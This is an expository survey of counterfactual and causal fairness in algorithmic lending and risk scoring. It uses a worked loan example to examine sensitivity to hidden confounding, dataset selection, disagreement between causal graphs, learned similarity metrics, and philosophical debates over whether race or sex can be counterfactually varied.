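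They applied it to the COMPAS data and treated a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how much the probability of a high score would change for women if they had been men, and for defendants under 30 if they had been older.

| Change | Prior offences | Charge | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
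| Woman to man | More than two | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Woman to man | More than two | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Felony | 0.01 to 0.25 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so an auditor who accepts the model could report the direction of the effect for those defendants. The size of the effect is very uncertain. For a woman with few prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, being a man might have raised the probability of a high score by as little as 8 percentage points or as much as 47. With the tolerance of 0.1 from *PC-Fairness*, all six cases would be undecided. For younger defendants with two or fewer prior offences, the procedure did not produce a stable answer.

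The counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues introduce the problem with a different diagram, in which racial bias among judges affects a defendant's criminal record. With that path in the graph, the effect would no longer be zero by construction. They also report a narrow interval, 0.23 to 0.28, for the part of the racial gap that does not run through causal paths. In a graph with no causal paths, that part is the whole observed gap, which was 0.25 and can be calculated directly from the records.

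The intervals also differ in meaning from the bounds in *PC-Fairness*. They cover 95 per cent of the models the procedure draws, and where the data can't distinguish between models, the analyst's starting assumptions determine how often it draws each one. In Eva's case, if an analyst starts by treating every value of ρ between −1 and 1 as equally likely, no data can change this. The middle 95 per cent therefore always runs from −0.95 to 0.95, and her twin's expected salary from 44.3 to 55.7. This interval excludes both the shift model and the reversal model, although the data contain no evidence against either. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst can use the smallest and largest values drawn to approximate the worst case.

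Bounds are harder to use for similarity than for auditing. A cautious lender might want to treat two people alike if they are twins under at least one model that fits the data. Eva's twin is a man who earns 56 under the shift model and a man who earns 44 under the reversal model, so the lender would have to give both men the same probability as Eva. But the two men belong to the same group, their salaries differ by 12, and both models place them 12 apart. The lender would have to ignore this difference or decide which model to believe.

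### Hidden factors and their distances

This problem is harder for learned representations, because their hidden factors have no agreed names or units. Suppose a model describes applicants by two independent factors, each following a bell curve with an average of zero and the same spread. Plotted on a plane, the applicants form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees produces two new factors that are also independent and follow the same bell curves. The part of the model that converts factors back into records can undo the rotation, so the new factors explain the data equally well.

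Rotating the data preserves ordinary distances, but not the distances that remain after an analyst removes a factor. For example, suppose two applicants are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the analyst decides that the second factor reflects group membership and drops it, the applicants are 1 apart. After a 45-degree rotation, the second applicant is at (0, 1.41), and dropping the second factor makes the distance between them 0.

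Other changes alter even the full distances. Suppose the angle of the turn increases smoothly with an applicant's distance from the centre, from zero at distance 1 to 180 degrees at distance 2. The cloud still looks the same and the factors are still independent. But an applicant at (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0) while one at (1, 0) stays in place, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 3. Training on the records alone gives no reason to prefer either distance.

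Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues trace the study of this problem to independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear, the sources are identifiable under certain conditions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the sources are not identifiable if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Twenty years later, Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that observing an additional variable can restore identifiability if the sources are independent given its value. Researchers have since used this result to separate meaningful features of images and other complex data. It has become one of the foundations of causal representation learning, the search for hidden variables with a causal meaning.

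The additional variable has to be informative about the factors, so group membership cannot be used if the factors are supposed to be independent of the group. A lender would need another variable, such as the year or region of the application, and would have to assume that it affects the factors in the required way.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues pursue a more modest goal that suits fairness better. They separate a known attribute from the combined effect of all unknown factors, without trying to separate those factors from one another. Monotonicity doesn't help when there are several factors, because it is unclear what would make one vector higher than another. They prove instead that, under smoothness conditions, the data determine the counterfactuals if some recorded variables account for all of the association between the attribute and the unknown factors, and if those variables vary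 enough.

Even then, the method recovers the factors only up to an invertible relabelling. This does not affect twins, because the same relabelling applies before and after the attribute changes. Chen and Du show more generally that models can label their noise terms differently and still produce the same result for every counterfactual. Relabelling can, however, change the distance between people who are not twins.

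Suppose U1 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and three people outside Ana's group earn 50, 40 and 30. Their noise terms are 0, −10 and −20, so the middle person is equally far from the other two on that scale. Their ranks are at about the 50th, 16th and 2nd percentiles, so by rank the middle person is 34 points from the highest earner and 14 from the lowest. Both scales give everyone the same twin and yield a causal fair metric, so an analyst who has correctly identified every twin still has to choose between them.

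## How far verdicts change with the model, the data and the training run

The set of equations an analyst has chosen may still be partly wrong. Suppose half of the salary gap of 10 in the loan example comes from a hidden common cause, because members of Ana's group more often live in a region where everybody earns less. Membership itself then lowers salary by only 5, and Ana's twin moves from (50, 15) to (45, 13.5).

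Whether this changes the verdict depends on the lender's rule. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose salary and savings total at least 60, and so refuses Ana, who has 50. Under the original equations her twin has 65 and gets the loan, so the refusal violates counterfactual fairness. Under the corrected equations her twin has 58.5, and the lender refuses them both. The twin's total falls by 1.3 for each point of the gap that comes from region, so the refusal is unfair only if region accounts for at most about 3.8 of the 10 points. With a threshold of 55, it would still be unfair if region accounted for up to about 7.7 points.

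This calculation is a simple sensitivity analysis. Without measuring the hidden cause, the analyst works out how strong it would have to be to overturn the result, then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible.

### Hidden common causes

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a four-step sensitivity analysis for models with additive noise.

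1. Fit the equations on the assumption that the noise terms are independent, calculate everyone's noise terms, and train a predictor on them. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the assumption is right.
2. Choose a correlation p between the noise terms and fit the equations again with that correlation built in.
3. Use the second set of equations to calculate each person's twin.
4. Apply the original predictor to the twin, and average the squared difference between the twin's prediction and the person's.

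The data cannot determine p, so the analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 for a range of values. With more than two features, an algorithm searches for the pattern of correlations that maximizes unfairness, with no correlation larger than a chosen limit.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this to the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of job satisfaction. In both, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off, and rose again at the end. For the law students, the level stretch ran from about 0.1 to 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last.

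The hidden causes in this analysis link one feature to another, whereas region in the loan example links group membership to a feature. Suppose a hidden trait such as ambition raises both salary and savings, so that an extra unit of salary adds only 0.2 to savings. To fit the same records, the direct effect of membership on savings must then be −3 instead of −2. Ana's twin gains 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 in savings, as before. With hidden causes of this kind, the same cancellation occurs in any linear model without interactions, so the unfairness in these experiments must come from curved or interacting terms in the equations, or from the fitting procedure. Ambition would still matter for path-specific fairness, because Ana's twin would have savings of 13 instead of 12 if the lender may count the salary gap.

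In both datasets, two ordinary predictors, one with and one without access to race, scored worse than the fair predictor at every level of confounding. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how differently they treated twins. A lender who refused everybody would treat all twins alike but could still score badly on distance from the fair predictor. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a fair predictor built on a faulty model beats an ordinary one.

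*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for hidden causes that affect group membership itself. A parameter Γ limits their strength, and Γ = 1 means there are none. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to Ana's group, and 40 per cent of them have a high salary, compared with 70 per cent of other applicants. Without a hidden cause, membership lowers the chance of a high salary by 30 percentage points. With Γ = 2, the hidden cause can at most double or halve a person's odds of belonging to the group. Membership could then lower the chance of a high salary by anything from 0 to 49 points.

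Schröder and colleagues derive bounds of this type for three average effects: the direct effect of the protected attribute, its indirect effect through features such as salary, and the spurious association that common causes produce. They train a neural network so that even the worst values within those bounds are small. On artificial data with a strong hidden cause, the bounds, averaged over five training runs, were as follows:

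| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair, assuming no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair, allowing for a hidden cause | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Under the assumption that there was no hidden cause, most of the indirect effect disappeared, but a direct effect remained. The bounds describe averages, so they do not show where any one person's twin would be.

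A sensitivity analysis can also strengthen a finding. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied which high-risk COVID-19 patients received the drug Paxlovid. They found a racial gap that unrecorded factors could not explain, even if those factors were as strong as the important recorded ones.

### Who gets into the data

A model can also be wrong because of who is in the records. Suppose U1 is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and membership lowers salary by 10. People in the group earn 30, 40 or 50, and people outside it earn 40, 50 or 60. If only those who earn at least 40 apply for loans, the group members in the lender's files earn 40 or 50 and average 45, while everyone else still averages 50. A lender who estimates the effect of membership from these averages will conclude that it lowers salary by 5 and place Ana's twin at (45, 13.5),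 although the correct twin is at (50, 15).

The lender wrongly assumes that noise terms have the same distribution in both groups. They do in the population but not among applicants, because members with a noise term of −10 never apply. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this problem is general. The usual models assume that the noise terms are independent and that the protected attribute has no causes. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, the condition that members of one group, had they belonged to the other, would on the whole have looked like its actual members. A randomised trial guarantees this by assigning people to groups at random. For law school applicants, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam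 and applied, with the same results as the women who did apply.

Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds for birth sex in the whole population, and ask when it survives selection into a dataset. They prove that it does only if, for every person,

person's chance of selection / selection rate of their group = twin's chance of selection / selection rate of the twin's group.

Ana is certain to apply and two-thirds of her group do, which gives 1.5. Her twin is also certain to apply, but so is everyone outside the group, which gives 1. The two values differ, so the condition fails.

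The same condition gives a test for the Adult census data. Women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to enter that dataset. Its compilers included everyone in the census sample who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met the rules was therefore certain to be included, and her twin's probability of inclusion would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. No model of the usual kind can therefore produce the right twins for Adult, whatever the true causes of income. The corresponding ratios are 0.753 for the law school data and 0.421 for German credit, but no equally clear rule decided who entered those datasets. A model that passes this test could still be wrong.

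This undermines much of the earlier evidence, since many experiments on causal fairness use the Adult dataset. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the path-specific methods of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa need the same assumption. They argue that when such a model is wrong, a predictor built to be counterfactually fair under it achieves only statistical parity within the dataset.

Selection tends to hide the disadvantage of people who overcame the most. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who still manages to apply is probably exceptional, but the model assigns them the same twin it would assign an average applicant.

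The twin could instead be defined as the person at the moment of applying, with a different sex but the same history. Fawkes and colleagues argue that it would then make no sense to adjust grades and test scores, because they came earlier. In the loan example, Ben would be the right comparison for Ana under this definition, and no causal model would be needed.

### Different graphs for the same records

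Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so analysts often use causal discovery algorithms, which search for graphs that fit the statistical patterns in the data. The algorithms make different assumptions and may return different graphs. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the Adult dataset. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to salary and further paths through marital status, hours worked and other features. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no path from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status.

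These differences affect who counts as someone's twin. Under the PC graph, changing a woman's sex also changes her hours and marital status, whereas under a graph in which sex affected only salary, both would stay the same. Zanna and colleagues did not calculate any fairness measure, so their comparison does not show how much the verdicts would differ.

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, calculated the effects of gender on death using records of 299 heart failure patients. They compared a graph drawn up with a medical expert to graphs from four algorithms. The expert's graph linked 27 pairs of variables, and the best algorithm recovered ten of them. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with the graph found by FCI. The indirect effect was −4.5 points with the expert's graph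 and +5.0 with FCI's.

The reversals may be noise, because the estimates under the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 points. That graph also contains loops, which the standard methods do not allow. A more solid result is that most features had different roles in the two graphs. Every feature that transmitted an effect of gender in the expert's graph, except ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps), was a background factor in the other. A twin would differ from the patient in such a feature under the expert's graph but share it under the other.

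In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much verdicts vary with the causal graph. They resample the data 100 times, collect every graph a causal discovery algorithm finds, and calculate a twin for each person under each graph. In a test on artificial data with a protected attribute and two features, the score that a logistic regression gave to a person's twin typically varied by about 0.11 across graphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the algorithm that neither feature could cause the protected attribute reduced this to about 0.02. For a random forest, the same information reduced the variation only from about 0.17 to 0.14, so the stability of a verdict depends on the classifier as well as the graph.

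Stable scores can still be wrong. When Valério and colleagues also ruled out any arrow from the protected attribute to the first feature, both the variation for logistic regression and the share of decisions that changed between people and their twins fell to about 0.01. An auditor who ruled out that arrow by mistake would report less discrimination with more confidence. Valério and colleagues also report that their method detected well-known biases in the COMPAS and Adult data with high confidence, even with few such restrictions, so disagreement between graphs does not always prevent a verdict.

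Methods for reducing unfairness are sensitive to the graph too. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) addresses this by working with graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. In one of its tests, on artificial data with ten variables, a predictor that used every feature had an average unfairness of 0.264. Predictors designed to be fair according to a graph learned from the data averaged about 0.08, and one that used the true graph had zero. The learned-graph results had a standard deviation of about 0.2, which suggests that the learned graph worked well for many datasets and failed badly for a few. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that, on the Adult dataset, the effects of dropping certain features from a model changed significantly when the data came from a neighbouring graph.

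*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) draws causal arrows between clusters of variables, which an algorithm can infer from data more reliably than arrows between single variables. But this limits it to a weaker criterion, interventional fairness, which concerns the effect of setting the protected attribute and does not compare each person with a counterfactual twin.

### Satisfying several models at once

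If experts cannot agree on a causal model, a lender might try to be fair under all the candidates. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Worlds Collide* that only classifiers that give everybody the same answer are exactly fair under every possible model.

In the loan example, even two models sharply limit how a lender can score applicants. Under the original equations, Ana's twin has a salary of 50 and savings of 15. If membership lowers salary by only 5, her twin has a salary of 45 and savings of 13.5. A lender who must treat twins alike under both models has to give both of these people Ana's score. The same reasoning applies to every applicant, so losing 5 in salary and 1.5 in savings can never change a score. If the score is linear, it can depend only on savings − 0.3 × salary. Someone who earns 20 and has savings of 6 would then get the same score as someone who earns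 100 and has savings of 30. A third model with a different direct effect on savings would rule out even this score.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference. A predictor f is approximately fair if, for every candidate model,

|f(person) − f(twin)| ≤ ε.

When a model gives a range of possible twins, the inequality has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Training adds a penalty for each model under which the difference exceeds ε. In the loan example, a lender who scores applicants by salary plus savings could add 11.75 points for members of Ana's group. Ana would then score 61.75, while her twin would score 65 under one model and 58.5 under the other, a difference of 3.25 in both cases. The lender can still use salary, but Ana's score doesn't exactly match her twin's under either model.

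Russell and colleagues tested the method on the law school data with Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 and Level 3 models, and on COMPAS with two graphs that differ in a few arrows. Accuracy fell as they reduced ε. On COMPAS, even the models trained under strict settings predicted reoffending much better than a constant prediction would.

They considered averaging over the models, weighting each by its probability, but rejected this because the average could be very unfair under one of them. But under their own method, a bad model on the list reduces accuracy as much as a good one. One of their two law school models was the additive model that Rosenblatt and Witter later rejected, so they may have given up some accuracy there without making the predictions fairer. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also objected that the method still needs a finite list of known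 candidate models, and that obtaining such a list is the hard part.

Another approach combines the experts' models before training anything. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) has experts vote on the arrows, and *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) also derives fair predictions from several models. Majority voting can create a loop that none of the experts believes in. For example, if three experts believe X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y, then the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X each get two of the three votes.

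### Learned metrics

A learned metric depends on the population it was trained on. In the loan example, the projection method ignores the direction (10, 5) that separates the groups, which puts Carl at distance zero from Ana and Dan at about 1.8 from Ana. If the lender had learned the direction in another region, where the groups differ by 10 in salary but only 2 in savings, Carl would be about 2.9 from Ana and Dan about 2.0. Dan would then be closer to Ana than Carl, even though no applicant's record had changed.

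Verdicts can also change with the training run. Neural networks start from random numbers, so two runs on the same records can produce different representations that do equally well on the training objective. Suppose the lender also records job tenure, which does not differ between the groups. A network trained to reduce each applicant to one number that predicts repayment and hides group membership might use job tenure in one run and salary − 2 × savings in the next, if the two predict repayment about equally well. The second run would group Ana with Carl, but the first would do so only if they had the same job tenure. Tests of accuracy and statistical parity would not reveal the change. The lender could detect it by training the metric several times and counting how many of each applicant's nearest neighbours stay the same.

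Random variation between runs can be as large as the unfairness an auditor is trying to measure. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, the predictor trained on the assumption of no hidden cause had an average direct effect of about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the five runs. Two auditors who each saw a different run could easily have reached different verdicts. Allowing for a hidden cause reduced the standard deviation to 0.02.

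The Lipschitz condition does offer some protection against errors in the metric. If the estimated distance between two people never exceeds the true one by more than η, a lender who satisfies the condition with the estimate also satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) + η

with the true distance d. Suppose membership really lowers salary by 5, but the lender uses a causal metric that assumes 10. The metric puts Ana's true twin, at (45, 13.5), at a distance of 5 instead of 0. If the lender divides distances by 20, η must be at least 0.25. A lender who approves Ana with probability 0.6 could then give her twin anything from 0.35 to 0.85, when the correct metric would require exactly 0.6. Underestimated distances, such as the zero between Ana and Carl here, do not cause violations but restrict the lender needlessly.

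This protection requires a limit on the error for every pair of people. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound for FACE can provide one because it limits the error in the whole matrix. However, the possible error in the squared distance grows with the squared difference between two people's embeddings, so the bound is least informative about people with very different records. Ehyaei and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent for a learned metric on Adult, but this does not limit the error for every pair. A metric that classifies most pairs correctly could still be badly wrong about a particular applicant and their twin.

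## Whether race or sex can be varied, and what moral judgement remains

To find Ana's twin, the lender changes A from 1 to 0 and keeps her noise terms. The arithmetic is the same whatever A stands for. If it stands for being a woman or being Black, however, some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the change describes anything definite. Their doubts rest on four premises:

- Manipulability: an attribute can be a cause only if the same person could have had a different one.
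- Modularity: a causal model can show the effects of an attribute only if one can change the attribute without directly changing the model's other variables.
- Social construction: race and sex consist partly of social relations, such as unequal pay, that causal models list among their effects.
- Indeterminacy: many imagined worlds would count as the one in which Ana is outside her group, and they give different answers.

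In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination, though they show how it seems to follow from modularity and social construction together. Manipulability and indeterminacy are separate reasons to doubt that causal models can represent it. The dispute also matters in law, because in 2020 the US Supreme Court described the test for sex discrimination at work as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

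### Whether an attribute can be a cause

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race or sex cannot be a cause in an experiment. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, and the patient is the same person either way. But Holland thought that changing an attribute would make the person a different unit of study. On this view, a supposed effect of race is only an association between race and outcomes.

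The practical difficulty of changing someone's race does not establish this. Mossé and colleagues point out that researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, yet they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers. Kusner and colleagues challenge the manipulability premise more directly by treating an intervention on race or sex as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. In one well-known experiment, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs with different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kusner and colleagues regard such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, the way others perceive it.

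They reply that a cause need not be a single thing that someone could switch. This works for each specific intervention, but it does not settle which interventions belong in the bundle. If only the name on Ana's application changes, her salary and savings stay the same, and her counterpart is Ben. If banks had also treated her savings as they treat other people's, her counterpart would be Dan. If employers had also paid her as they pay people outside her group, it would be Carl. Each of these cases has a definite answer in the loan model, but the question "What if Ana had not belonged to her group?" has one only after someone lists the changes it includes.

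Two related replies replace race as a whole with something easier to change. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a composite whose constituents can be varied separately, and count it as discrimination if any of them causes worse treatment. But whether a lender who relies on postcodes discriminates by race may then depend on whether neighbourhood is a constituent. Greiner and Rubin (2011) instead vary the decision-maker's perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference, and note that its users commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the American legal term for direct discrimination. For Ana, changing the lender's perception always leads to Ben, because it cannot alter what employers paid her in the past.

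### Whether membership can be separated from its effects

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the debate about manipulability misses the main problem. She accepts that investigators can work around the practical limits, but she rejects the idea of two people who are identical except for their race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to see how people in New York treat him as a white man.

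She argues that American racial categories grew out of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation. Skin colour and names became signs of race through those practices. If race consists of these social relations, an analyst who removes them to isolate "race alone" is left with only the signs.

Mossé and colleagues use a CV to illustrate the problem. Suppose an analyst changes an applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. The name and degree now have a different social meaning, so the analyst has not really held them fixed. Race is related to such names somewhat as a colour is to its shades, since nobody can turn a red object blue and keep it crimson. A model that treats race and the name as separate variables, one causing the other, violates modularity.

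Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex in 2020. The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom others systematically subordinate in some respect because of bodily features they associate with a female role in reproduction. On this definition, the argument might apply because lower pay could be part of being a woman in a particular society. If A marked women in the loan example, the arrow from A to salary would then misrepresent the deduction of 10 as simply an effect of A.

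The objection needs a thick version of social construction, which counts a person's social position as part of their race, along with appearance and ancestry. On a thin version, social practices explain why race matters, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, so salary and education can be effects of race. Even on the thick version, a member of Ana's group could earn 50 and still belong to the group. The pay gap may help to constitute the group even if Ana's own salary isn't what makes her a member. The objection therefore seems stronger against models that separate race from names or neighbourhoods than against models that separate it from one person's salary.

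Álvarez and Ruggieri respond to Kohler-Hausmann with their adjusted comparator, which would match Ana with someone like Carl. They thus deny that a causal test has to compare people who are otherwise identical. But they still represent membership and salary as separate variables joined by an arrow, so they do not answer the modularity objection.

Álvarez and Ruggieri also complain that Kohler-Hausmann provides no alternative to the counterfactual model. She does offer an alternative definition of discrimination, as a practice that acts on or reproduces an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way, but she gives no procedure for applying it. She says that doing so would require both a theory of the category and a theory of justice, which she leaves to other work.

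Mossé and colleagues reject a different assumption, that race and its constituents must appear in the same model. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, an object's shade causes the pecking, and in a simpler one its colour does. A rule called an alignment assigns each shade to a colour, and the models are causally consistent if changing crimson to cyan has the same effect in the detailed model as changing red to blue in the simpler one. On this proposal, race is a coarse summary of appearance, ancestry and social position. Nobody can change it without changing some of these, but that is no more mysterious than being unable to change an object's colour without changing its shade.

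This shows that social construction does not by itself rule out causal models. But causal consistency is a demanding condition. Any change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird, whereas different ways of changing Ana's membership have different effects on her loan. With a threshold of 60 for salary and savings combined, the lender would still refuse her if only her name changed, but would approve her if her pay and savings changed too. Membership has no single effect on the decision until someone chooses which of its constituents to vary. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice requires a normative judgement and present their framework as a way to make that judgement explicit.

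### Which imagined world to use

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, illustrate this indeterminacy with Nora, whom a university rejects. They ask whether it would have admitted her had she not been Latina. On one standard theory, it would have if it admits her in the possible worlds most like ours in which she is not Latina. But likeness is vague, so the answer depends on which resemblances count. For example, most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world in which the button failed would resemble ours far more closely than one devastated by war.

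A structural causal model removes the vagueness about what it means to vary race or sex by changing that attribute, A, and keeping the noise terms and all other equations the same. Pearl defends this approach by arguing that people experience the same world and share a mental model of its causes. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see the world from different positions and form different models of it, which leaves it unclear which model to use.

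They also mistakenly claim that counterfactual fairness assumes that everything about a person except the protected attribute stays the same. The definition lets the effects of group membership change too, which is why Ana's twin earns 10 more than she does. Their criticism fits a cruder test that changes only the entry for race in someone's record.

They are more convincing when they ask developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why they hold some features fixed. They reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to "race perception" because people do not agree on what race is. This is a fair objection to treating an experiment with names as a measure of the whole effect of race. It goes too far as an objection to the experiment itself, which can show that employers respond to names whatever race is.

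Kohler-Hausmann argues that the moral question comes before the causal one. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cowardly" does. Suppose an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason is her need for physical accommodations, not her pregnancy. Calling this pregnancy discrimination requires knowing that pregnancy involves such needs and believing that it is unfair to dismiss someone for them. She thinks experiments with names are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials should get the same response. People agree much less about whether a lender should make up for what employers did to Ana.

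### Keeping membership fixed

Another kind of counterfactual leaves A unchanged. The lender can ask what would have had to be different for Ana, as a member of her group, to get the loan.

This is a backtracking counterfactual, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, made precise for structural causal models. An ordinary counterfactual keeps the noise terms and overrides an equation. A backtracking one keeps every equation and varies the noise terms. With A fixed at 1, the sum of Ana's salary and savings is

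50 + 1.3 × U1 + U2.

Her noise terms are both zero, so she falls short of 60. She would have reached 60 with U1 = 7.7, which gives a salary of 47.7 and savings of 12.3, or with U2 = 10, which leaves her salary at 40 and raises her savings to 20. Many combinations of the two would also reach 60.

To weigh these alternatives, the analyst specifies a backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U), the probability of each alternative set of noise terms U* given the actual set U. One option is to make it proportional to

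exp(−d(U*, U)),

so that alternatives become less probable with distance. The analyst then keeps only the combinations of U and U* that fit both Ana's actual record and the imagined outcome, and runs the unchanged equations on U*. If d is half the squared Euclidean distance, the most probable way for Ana to reach 60 is a salary of about 44.8 and savings of about 15.2. A different weighting of the noise terms would give a different answer. The method thus needs a distance between noise terms, which is also what a causal fair metric leaves someone to choose.

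Backtracking requires less causal knowledge in one respect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that its answers depend only on how the noise terms determine the final values. If two variables are always equal, the answers are the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both copy a hidden cause.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, built a fairness criterion on this idea. The analyst first picks an opportunity set S, the changeable variables that represent a person's opportunities. A predictor Ŷ is fair to someone with record x in group a, whose actual prediction is y, if for every possible prediction y*

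P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*).

The left side describes what this person's opportunity variables might look like if the prediction were y*, and the right side describes the same for the whole population. In the default version, the analyst redraws the changeable noise terms from the population and holds fixed whatever a person cannot change, such as race.

The table applies this version to three lenders, assuming that the noise terms have the same distribution in both groups.

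| Lending rule | S contains only the noise terms | S also contains salary |
|---|---|---|
| Approve totals of 60 or more | Fails | Fails |
| Add 15 points for Ana's group, then approve totals of 60 or more | Passes | Fails |
| Decide by lottery | Passes | Fails |

Under the first rule, members of Ana's group need 1.3 × U1 + U2 to be at least 10, while others need it to be at least −5. Adding 15 points to members' scores removes the difference. But if the opportunity set includes salary, no rule passes, because a member always earns 10 less than a non-member with the same noise terms.

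Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 5,000 law students. They tested a random predictor, one that used all features, one that ignored race and sex, and a counterfactually fair one based on the Level 3 model. With the entrance exam score in the opportunity set, none of the four met the criterion. They conclude that fairness would then require changing the process that produced the unequal scores. The alternative is to judge the inequality acceptable and leave the score out of S. That choice is much like deciding which paths to permit in path-specific fairness.

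The criterion does not require Ana's twin, so someone who accepts all the premises about manipulability and social construction can still use it. In the default version, however, the analyst replaces Ana's noise terms with random ones, so her own salary and savings do not affect the result. Every member of her group gets the same result, which makes the criterion less individual than its definition suggests. Bynum and colleagues allow other backtracking conditionals that would keep more of her record.

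The results can also depend on equations that the data do not determine. In the reversal model, where U1 lowers salaries inside the group, the lender that adds 15 points would tend to approve members with low values of U1 and non-members with high values. That lender would fail the criterion, although its records would look the same.

### Four objections to any similarity metric

Even if people agreed on the answers to the causal questions, there would be other problems with individual fairness. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives four reasons why individual fairness cannot define fairness and why nobody should rely on it alone.

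He starts with cases in which similar people receive similar treatment, but all of it is bad. In one, a college's software recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, developers raise everyone's predicted risk of reoffending by the same large amount for no reason. Everyone affected can complain of unfairness.

Causal and learned metrics do not help here, because a lender who refuses everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition under every metric and also treats twins alike. Fleisher argues that such a lender is unfair, rather than wrong in some other way, such as being unjust. His reasons are that fairness usually requires treatment that people could not reasonably reject, and that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair. Even if "unfair" is the wrong word, a lender who satisfies individual fairness may still treat people badly.

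His next objection is that a metric learned from people's judgements will inherit any bias they share, because averaging many answers removes only random errors. If most judges look only at salary and savings, they will match Ana with Ben, and asking ten thousand more people will not change the result. Using past decisions as labels instead brings in the biases of the people who made them.

A causal notion partly avoids this bias because nobody has to judge directly whom Ana resembles, but the people who draw the causal graph can still be biased. An analyst who assumes that women choose lower pay may treat the salary gap as a relevant difference and so match Ana with Dan, though that assumption is at least explicit. Fleisher recommends checking a learned metric against group measures, which may reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

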